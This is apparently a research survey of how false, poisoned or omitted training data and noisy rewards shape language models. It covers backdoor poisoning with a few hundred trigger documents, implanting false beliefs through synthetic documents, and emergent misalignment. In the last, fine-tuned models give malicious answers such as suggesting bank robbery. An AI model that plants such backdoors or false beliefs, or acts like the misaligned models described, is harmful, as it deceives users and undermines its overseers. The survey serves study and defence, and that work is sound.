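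The smallest table produced an exception that Krestnikov can't explain. With a single offset, the false rule adds the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem. Although no rule could be more consistent, the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, and as high as 62.6% in the smallest model. Each problem has only one wrong answer and the lengths match, so neither of the known artefacts can be responsible. The rule leaves the rest of each solution correct, and the conflict with those later steps may lower the false answer's share. Another experiment gives this explanation some support. When Krestnikov added checks that tied one kind of calculation to another, the correct solution won more of the pairwise comparisons against a consistent falsehood, though he did not measure the summed share.

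The advantage over random errors may also depend on the type of network. Krestnikov switched to a newer design at 418 million parameters, and a model of nearly the same size with the older design reached only 51.2% on new problems. The runs above one billion parameters covered less than half of the training data, with two runs per condition. Nearly all the evidence comes from formal mathematics. In one test on Wikipedia paragraphs, he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models again showed no preference for the original. Random replacements allowed too many possible errors for the summed share to work.

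### False facts about the world

Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge that could count against a false rule. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much such knowledge helps a trained model resist false claims. They wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which a false claim was true, generated 40,000 varied documents consistent with each description, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

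Models absorbed plausible falsehoods. A model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models also kept most of the false claims after a warning that their training had included something false, and after four rounds of argument with another model. They held claims that contradicted basic science or history less firmly. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Existing knowledge therefore offers some protection, mainly against claims that conflict with much of it.

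Governments produce consistent content on a much larger scale. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom. This cross-country comparison shows only a correlation, and much of what state media publish is true, so it doesn't measure how much falsehood the models absorbed. But frequency could matter a lot in smaller languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

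Some people may publish false statements for language models to train on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, cites investigations of a pro-Russian network that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to fill training data than to reach human readers. The model's developers screen their data for such material before training.

### Poisoned documents

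People who poison a language model's training data often try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on amounts of text proportional to their size, and added a fixed number of documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 such documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

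This result is compatible with the experiments in which the mix of true and false examples decided the outcome. The mix mattered there because true and false solutions to the same problem competed, whereas all or nearly all documents that contain a rare trigger are poisoned, however large the rest of the corpus is. The result is also compatible with the adversarial bounds, which limit a learner's average error over all inputs, because only a tiny fraction of inputs contain the trigger.

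Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled images of other digits. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. When all the training images of 0 to 4 were poisoned, both the patch and the shapes of those digits predicted the false label, but once the clean images were added, only the patch did. The researchers found the same effect in language models, and warn that testing a suspicious set of examples on its own can make it look harmless.

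Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, claims the finding only for simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and the study did not test whether backdoors survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant. A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found that a backdoor could survive such later training and grew stronger with model size, but weakened sharply when poisoned text was very rare. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, matters in fine-tuning too. Planted text must also get through web crawling and filtering to reach a model, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is feasible for text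 posted on public discussion pages.

The share of bad data still affects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training data grew. This damage followed a power law, Cεᵃ. In a smooth model of training, the exponent *a* would normally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of the useful information.

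### An adversary who can only remove documents

An adversary who can delete documents but not write or alter them can't plant a backdoor on a phrase that appears nowhere in the corpus, or teach a model an invented fact that no document states or suggests. If the corpus contains only correct solutions to a type of problem, deleting some of them leaves only correct ones. The model may learn too little and make mistakes, but the adversary can't choose a particular wrong answer for it to give.

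If a consistent falsehood is already present, the adversary can make it more common by deleting the truth. Krestnikov's results on frequency are the closest evidence, although he varied the mix directly instead of deleting texts. Suppose a corpus has 100 correct solutions and 100 that follow one false rule. Deleting 33 of the correct ones raises the false share to about 60%, the level at which the false solution ranked higher in 72% of pairs. Deleting 75 raises it to 80%. An adversary who could rewrite correct solutions to follow the false rule would need to change only 20 to reach 60%, or 60 to reach 80%. Deletion would probably achieve less with random errors, because the remaining errors would still be divided among many different answers.

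The more widely a truth has spread, the more documents an adversary has to delete to suppress it. If 1,000 documents state a fact and 10 contradict it in the same way, the adversary has to delete 997 of the 1,000 to make about 80% of the remaining documents false. An adversary who plants documents around a new trigger doesn't have to delete anything, because no existing text contradicts them.

An adversary can mislead a model without using any false documents, for example by deleting every complaint about a software update. Reviewers can also do this by leaving failures unmarked. Checking the remaining documents for accuracy would find no errors. Only comparing them with an outside record, such as an earlier copy of the same sites, would reveal that complaints were missing.

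## What do models generalise from false examples and from omitted ones?

The false examples discussed so far mostly affected answers to similar questions. They can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, apparently because training makes the model more like an author who would write such data. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the effect is much smaller when instructions in the training data openly ask for the bad behaviour. Omitting examples has narrower effects. A model trained without text on a topic knows less about it, but can still use information a user supplies and can sometimes work out the missing answers.

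### Bad advice on one subject

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small dataset that paired ordinary requests for Python code with answers containing hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions and sometimes promoted anti-human views, while models trained on matched harmless data did not. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

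Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, perhaps because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grading excluded as incoherent.

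The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, so the model could not have copied its malicious behaviour from the training answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

A partly wrong dataset can also have this effect. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when only 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, whereas code took 75% incorrect answers and the effect was mild. Unlike documents that plant a backdoor, these wrong answers had correct ones on the same subject working against them.

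### The author a model imitates

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many components called features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Wang and colleagues looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the answers changed.

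The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. References to a character, such as a "bad boy persona", sometimes appeared in the reasoning models' written reasoning.

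Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. Those characters' other habits then appear in answers on other subjects.

A simplified calculation shows how this could depend on the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model can imitate only two advisers, a careful one who is wrong 1% of the time and a bad one who is wrong 90% of the time. Each wrong answer in the data multiplies the odds for the bad adviser by 90, and each right answer divides them by about 10. The bad adviser therefore fits the data better once more than about 34% of the answers are wrong. Real models can blend characters, and the different results for health and code show there is no universal threshold.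 In this calculation, an omitted answer leaves the odds unchanged, unless the pattern of gaps is evidence of who chose them.

The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, although the models still gave no misaligned answers in tests. A small share of bad data may therefore change a model before the change appears in its answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining, although retraining a model without such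 stories would be a stronger test.

### Rival explanations

The loss of safety training cannot fully explain why models become misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers, a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Models can also become misaligned without training on falsehoods. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers from models fine-tuned on unusual tastes. Of the coherent responses from a model trained on aesthetic preferences, 5.9% were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another group's experiment with insecure code. Perhaps models associate odd tastes with unpleasant characters. But almost a quarter of the aesthetic model's 1,200 responses were incoherent, so the training may have disrupted the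 model more generally.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between a model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts and its average activity on the training prompts. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

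Li and colleagues found that misalignment fell by about half on average when they presented the same material as code instead of advice. They also compared the fine-tuned models with original models instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave harmful answers with no consistent relation to distance, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona explanation.

That comparison is weak evidence, because an instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, while a character learned from examples may appear mainly in similar contexts. The results for the instructed models also varied widely, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69. Distance from the training data helps predict where misalignment will appear, but the persona explanation, unlike distance, explains why a model trained on bad advice about cars suggests robbing a bank.

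There is better evidence against a single evil character shared by all these models. Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets change internally in similar directions. Li and colleagues confirmed this for models trained on medical and financial advice, but found almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction from its activity cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues likewise found that insecure code activated a different mix of features from bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that even similar directions would not show that the same parts of the network are responsible.

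Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, without moving it towards a particular harmful one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the differences between its characters. If the assistant still became harmful, losing those differences could not be the cause.

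### How well the effect replicates

Many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its measured size depends heavily on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They point out that most studies use a small set of questions from the original work, and that results change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment also misbehaved in very different ways.

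Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in one model but traced a related finding to a difference in answer length. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored a misaligned model. Rao and colleagues first saw an even faster recovery, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model then seemed to resist further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues used different data, so their result may still hold, but answer length is another property of the source that a model can learn.

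### Marking the bad examples

If bad examples do harm because of what they imply about their author, a trainer can supply a different explanation for them. Betley and colleagues had already found that training on insecure code did less harm when the user in the examples asked for it for educational purposes. Inoculation prompting generalises this idea. The training prompts include an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, which the trainer leaves out when people use the model.

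Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This almost eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it without the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar reduction in three other models, where the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

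A simpler experiment shows why marking a bad example is more like deleting it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on maths answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered in French without the instruction. The Spanish answers were still in the data, but they no longer affected which language the model used by default, much as if the trainer had deleted them.

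The instruction works by making the bad answer more probable. Suppose a model gives that answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. Under the logarithmic loss, training raises the answer's score in proportion to one minus its probability. The instruction cuts this factor from 0.99 to 0.10, so the example changes the model much less.

Marking can also preserve the useful part of an example, which deletion would lose. In another experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model learned to use capitals while answering in English, although it used them less often than when trained without the instruction.

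The content of the mark matters. An instruction that described subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that did not mention errors failed, and so did a meaningless string of symbols. The trainer does not always need to know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues took a dataset where a trigger accompanied insecure code and added the same instruction to every example, describing an assistant that is evil only when the prompt contains an unusual token. This greatly weakened the backdoor, although the instruction neither named the trigger nor identified the poisoned examples.

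Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that an instruction works better if it strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour before training. When they trained a model on playful, brief answers with an instruction to be brief, it learned to be playful but learned almost nothing about being brief. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many instructions fail to elicit the behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

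Some of the apparent benefit may come simply from changing the prompt between training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a forum post that examines seven set-ups, warns that a model may tie whatever it learns to the training prompt and show less of it when that prompt is absent. Tan and colleagues' near-identical instruction was also absent during testing, yet it failed, which suggests that the change of prompt does not explain their main result.

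Even when false examples are marked as false, a model can learn the behaviour and associate it with the marker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could pass ordinary tests but become broadly misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training context. The same could happen when the bad data was mixed with good data or followed by training on good data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a meaningful trigger can confine misalignment to prompts that contain it, even if the training data include no good examples for contrast.

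### Facts implanted through documents

The apparent source seems to matter less when a model learns a false fact. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that presented false claims as true, and varied whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. This made no clear difference to how firmly the training instilled the claims. Stating the claims directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered much more, and obviously artificial documents could still be effective.

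This does not show that models always ignore credibility. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured sources that looked trustworthy when the training data conflicted. In their own experiment, the new documents all supported the same claim, so they gave the model no conflicting account to favour.

They judged the depth of a belief by whether the model used the claim in related tasks, kept it under challenge and represented it internally like a true statement. When the claim was only stated in a prompt, the model often used it in related tasks but abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents worked much better. It usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more for implausible claims. Varied documents and paraphrases of one description both taught the model to repeat the claim, but varied documents made it more likely to use the claim in indirect reasoning, such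 as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs from a false baking temperature.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. The probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted claims, still identified most of the false claims, but it failed on the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended. A detectable difference does not prove that the model treats a claim as false, because the artificial documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

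Each document began with a meaningless tag. The tag and the ordinary web text in the training mix together made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but the model still held the claim when the tag was absent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) marked each training document more informatively, with a prompt above it that stated the false fact. Models trained this way held the fact more firmly than a model that had only been told it in a prompt, but less firmly under repeated challenge than models trained on unmarked documents. That last difference may not be due to the marking alone, because the researchers used 200 to 500 documents for each marked fact and 10,000 for each unmarked one.

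### Leaving a subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both omission and false documents in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using filters to remove text related to hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, excluding questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. Accuracy was 43% without filtering and about 35% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. In a version of the test that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

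The filtered models also resisted 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training.

O'Brien and colleagues expected false documents to strengthen the protection from filtering. They had another model rewrite scientific text on the subject, once with errors a non-expert would not notice and once with much cruder changes, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. The false documents slightly slowed later learning on one multiple-choice test, but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. On other tests, they often raised the filtered models' scores.

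This experiment compares a corpus with the true documents removed to one in which false documents partly replace them. It does not show what would happen if false documents appeared alongside the true ones in an unfiltered corpus. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. They also altered each document separately, so the errors probably did not form a coherent account. That would fit the findings of Slocum and colleagues that consistency matters and of Krestnikov that scattered errors compete with one another.

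Omitting an answer does not stop a model from working it out. Krestnikov's models, for example, were trained only on correct solutions and learned to favour the right answers to new problems. A model can also find clues in the question. The filtered models still scored between 49% and 57% on the questions that O'Brien and colleagues set aside as guessable from the options.

Filtering also seems less effective against general habits than against detailed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and examples in a prompt led it into harmful answers more easily. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn precise scientific facts, but can adopt a harmful manner without them. The models were small,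 so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding another safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filtered model's ability to use supplied text could be an advantage when people can reach the model only through its developer's service, because the developer could give trusted users access to a database of the omitted material and withhold it from everyone else.

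## What do faulty or missing rewards do when the model cannot influence them?

Unlike documents, which show a model what to write, preference labels and rewards only score answers that already exist, so a fault in them changes which of those answers training makes more likely. Random errors mostly slow learning, and missing rewards slow it less than false ones. Wrong reference answers copied from the model's own mistakes do more damage, because they reward the same mistake every time the question comes up. Some models also improve under rewards that carry no information, which makes several of the experiments hard to interpret.

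### Flipped and discarded comparisons

Suppose a reviewer compares two patches for the same bug, A and B, and records which is better. A reward model gives each patch a score, and *d* is A's score minus B's. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that the reviewer prefers A to

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

If the recorded choice is A, the loss is −log σ(d), and a training step raises *d* in proportion to 1 − σ(d). If it is B, the step lowers *d* in proportion to σ(d). A discarded comparison adds nothing to the loss, so it doesn't change *d*.

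A flipped comparison does the most harm where the reward model is already right. Suppose A is better and the model gives this a 95% probability. A correct label then pushes *d* up with a strength of 0.05, while a flipped one pushes it down with a strength of 0.95, so one flip offsets 19 correct labels. Discarding the comparison would have lost only the correct label's push of 0.05.

With many comparisons, flips compress the scores, as they compress probabilities in classification. If reviewers would prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of the records are flipped, the recorded share is 74%, and the score gap *d* settles at about 1.05 instead of 2.2. If 20% of the comparisons are missing at random instead, *d* still settles at 2.2, with a standard error about 12% larger. Flips also distort the spacing of the scores. If A scores 2.2 above B and B scores 2.2 above C, then A should score 4.4 above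 C. After 20% flips, the records imply gaps of about 1.05 for each of the smaller two and 1.34 for the large one, and no set of scores fits all three.

Compressing the rewards matters when training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as it often does. Halving all the rewards then has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, measured how much a worse reward model hurts the language model trained with it. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests three times, each time with a different version of one reward model. The three versions judged 85%, 75% and 65% of held-out responses correctly. GPT-4o then compared the resulting models on 200 requests. The model trained with the 85% version had a net lead of 25 points over the one trained with the 65% version. Its net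 lead over the one trained with the 75% version was 4 points, which is too small to mean much with 200 requests.

These reward models had trained for different lengths of time, so their errors were not random flips. The least accurate version also gave scores that varied much less (a variance of 0.07, against 0.19 for the best), and Lv and colleagues could not separate the effects of the errors and the lower variance. Errors that depend on the content of the answers may be harder to handle. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, cites an experiment on preferences in which such errors badly degraded a method designed to resist noise. In some settings, a method with no explicit defence often did better.

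### Why random errors shrink the update

In mathematics and programming, trainers usually replace the reward model with a verifier that returns 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. A perfect verifier would give the oracle reward *c*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier makes random errors with false-positive rate *a* and false-negative rate *b*, an answer's average reward is *a* + *J* × *c*, where *J* = 1 − *a* − *b* is Youden's J.

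For each answer the model writes, let *g* be the change to its parameters that would make that answer more likely (the gradient of the answer's log probability). A policy-gradient method multiplies each *g* by the answer's reward and takes the average. Writing E for the average over the model's own answers, the expected update is

E[reward × g] = a × E[g] + J × E[c × g].

The first term is zero. Probabilities always add up to one, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely, and *g* averages to zero over the model's own answers. The remaining term is *J* times the update that the oracle reward would give. Random errors therefore shorten the average step but don't change its direction, as long as *J* is positive. If the errors depended on the content of the answer, *a* and *J* would vary from answer to answer and could not be factored out of the average.

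A verifier that flips 20% of rewards has a *J* of 0.6, so the average update is 0.6 times the clean one. If instead 40% of rewards are missing at random and the trainer skips those answers, the average update over all answers, including the skipped ones, is also 0.6 times the clean one. But the update varies less by chance when rewards are missing. If the model gets a question right half the time and the trainer subtracts the average reward of ½, each scored answer pushes the model toward or away from that answer with a strength of ½. Flipping a reward reverses the push without weakening it, so the variance is as large as with clean rewards. Skipping an answer removes its push, so the variance falls to 60% of the clean level.

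The number of clean rewards that would give an equally precise update depends on the squared average divided by the variance. This number is 0.6² = 36% of the total with flips and 0.6² / 0.6 = 60% with gaps, the same percentages as for labels.

Real verifiers differ widely in *J*. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) treats the verifier as a channel with separate false-positive and false-negative rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper found that a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a *J* of 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a *J* of 0.50.

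### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this analysis into a theory of how accuracy changes during training. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most recent experiments use. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In their equations, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when *J* is positive, stays the same when *J* is zero and grows when *J* is negative. Noise that leaves *J* positive therefore only slows learning. With a *J* of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

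Those equations describe the average update and leave out sampling noise. By the calculation above, when *J* is 0.5, each update also needs about four times as many answers to reach the same precision.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps while flipping the test suites' verdicts at chosen rates. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on new problems. Each figure below is an average of five runs.

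| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As predicted, the sign of *J* determined the direction. With even a slightly negative *J*, the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that this model wrote longer answers that hit the length limit and got zero reward whether or not they were on the right track, which lowered *J* further.

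At a *J* of 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the result they cite suggests that false negatives should be more harmful. It predicts that, on questions the model has nearly mastered, errors should disappear faster if the verifier has no false negatives. A more likely explanation is the division by the standard deviation, which makes the average gap between right and wrong answers equal to *J* divided by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. For a question that the model gets right 13% of the time, the gap is 3.0 with clean rewards, 1.5 with 70% false negatives and 0.7 with 70% false positives. False positives scatter rewards among the many wrong answers, which raises the standard deviation and shrinks every update. The same formula implies that false negatives become more harmful once the model gets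 a question right more than half the time.

The evidence that noise leaves the final result unchanged is weaker, because all the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction on two smaller Qwen models and school maths problems by letting the models write more answers per question. The models trained with noise remained less accurate even with much more computation.

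The theory predicts a lasting gap if training penalises distance from the starting model. The reward and the penalty then balance at a point that depends on *J*, so a noisier verifier leaves more wrong answers however long training runs. This may partly explain the large losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in that paper lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, when training used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. *J* also doesn't describe what happens outside the training task. According to the survey, uncorrected noise in experiments by Cai and colleagues lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, from 73.9 to 43.9 on a school science test.

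### Flipping whole questions

Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions rather than for single answers, so every right answer to a flipped question got 0 and every wrong one got 1. Qwen-2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. With 40% of questions flipped (*J* = 0.2), it still peaked at 72.02%. With 50% flipped (*J* = 0), training failed.

Llama-3.1-8B did far worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. Its *J* was 0.4, twice that of the Qwen model that reached 72%, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, since it also learned less from clean rewards.

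Another of their experiments shows how little of Qwen's improvement depended on correct rewards. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to", with a deduction for repetition, and never checked the answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. Correct rewards raised the peak by only another 5.6 points, and the model kept 1.8 of those points when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions. By this measure, the noise removed about two-thirds of the verifier's contribution. The phrase bonus also helped the weakest reward model. When Lv and colleagues added it to low scores, the 65% version's deficit against the 85% version fell from 25 points to 8.

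In an experiment that the survey describes, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping rewards for individual answers did more harm than flipping them for whole groups (all the answers to a question), the opposite of what Lv and colleagues expected. Flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is possibly because many groups contain only right answers or only wrong ones. If every reward in such a group flips, the rewards are still identical and the model learns nothing from them. If only one flips, the update favors a wrong answer or penalizes a right one.

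### Wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes

A maths verifier usually compares the model's answer with a reference answer, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, makes one particular mistake 40% of the time and makes other mistakes the remaining 30%. If the reference answer is the common mistake, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts four in seven of the wrong ones. For this question, the false-negative rate is 100%, the false-positive rate is 57% and *J* is −0.57.

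If half the questions have references like this and the rest are correct, the average *J* is still about 0.2. The errors never average out, because the model can tell one question from another and each question has the same reference on every visit. The random-error analysis, which would predict slow progress, therefore doesn't apply here. Training improves the answers to some questions and reinforces the mistakes on others, and further passes through the data do the same. Even within a single question, the false positives aren't random, because they all fall on one wrong answer.

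In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a training set that other researchers had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked wrong. Those researchers had reported that the same model still learned well from it. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of the answers were right, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. They removed these and trained the model on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose reference answers were all wrong.

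Training with wrong references left accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training with correct ones, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. A reward just for putting the answer in a box did as well or better. The model trained on wrong references earned average rewards 149% higher than the one trained on correct references, because it already tended to make the mistakes in those wrong references. Its outputs also became less varied, and Zhu and Kang call this process a "confirmation bias loop".

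The model trained on wrong references solved more problems on a single attempt than the untrained model. But when both had several attempts at each problem, which tests whether a model can still find the right answer at all, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer. The training had therefore made some right answers harder for it to find.

The damage grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over the benchmarks, so "destructive" is too strong at low rates. With 50% wrong references, Zhu and Kang tried five improved training methods, including one that corrects the loss using the true error rates. None consistently beat plain GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. Such corrections assume one error rate for all right responses and another for all wrong ones, but wrong references make both rates differ from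 question to question.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset of questions that models answer by writing database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original questions than on the corrected ones. The experiment did not compare false references with missing ones, which would have required another run without the 372 faulty questions.

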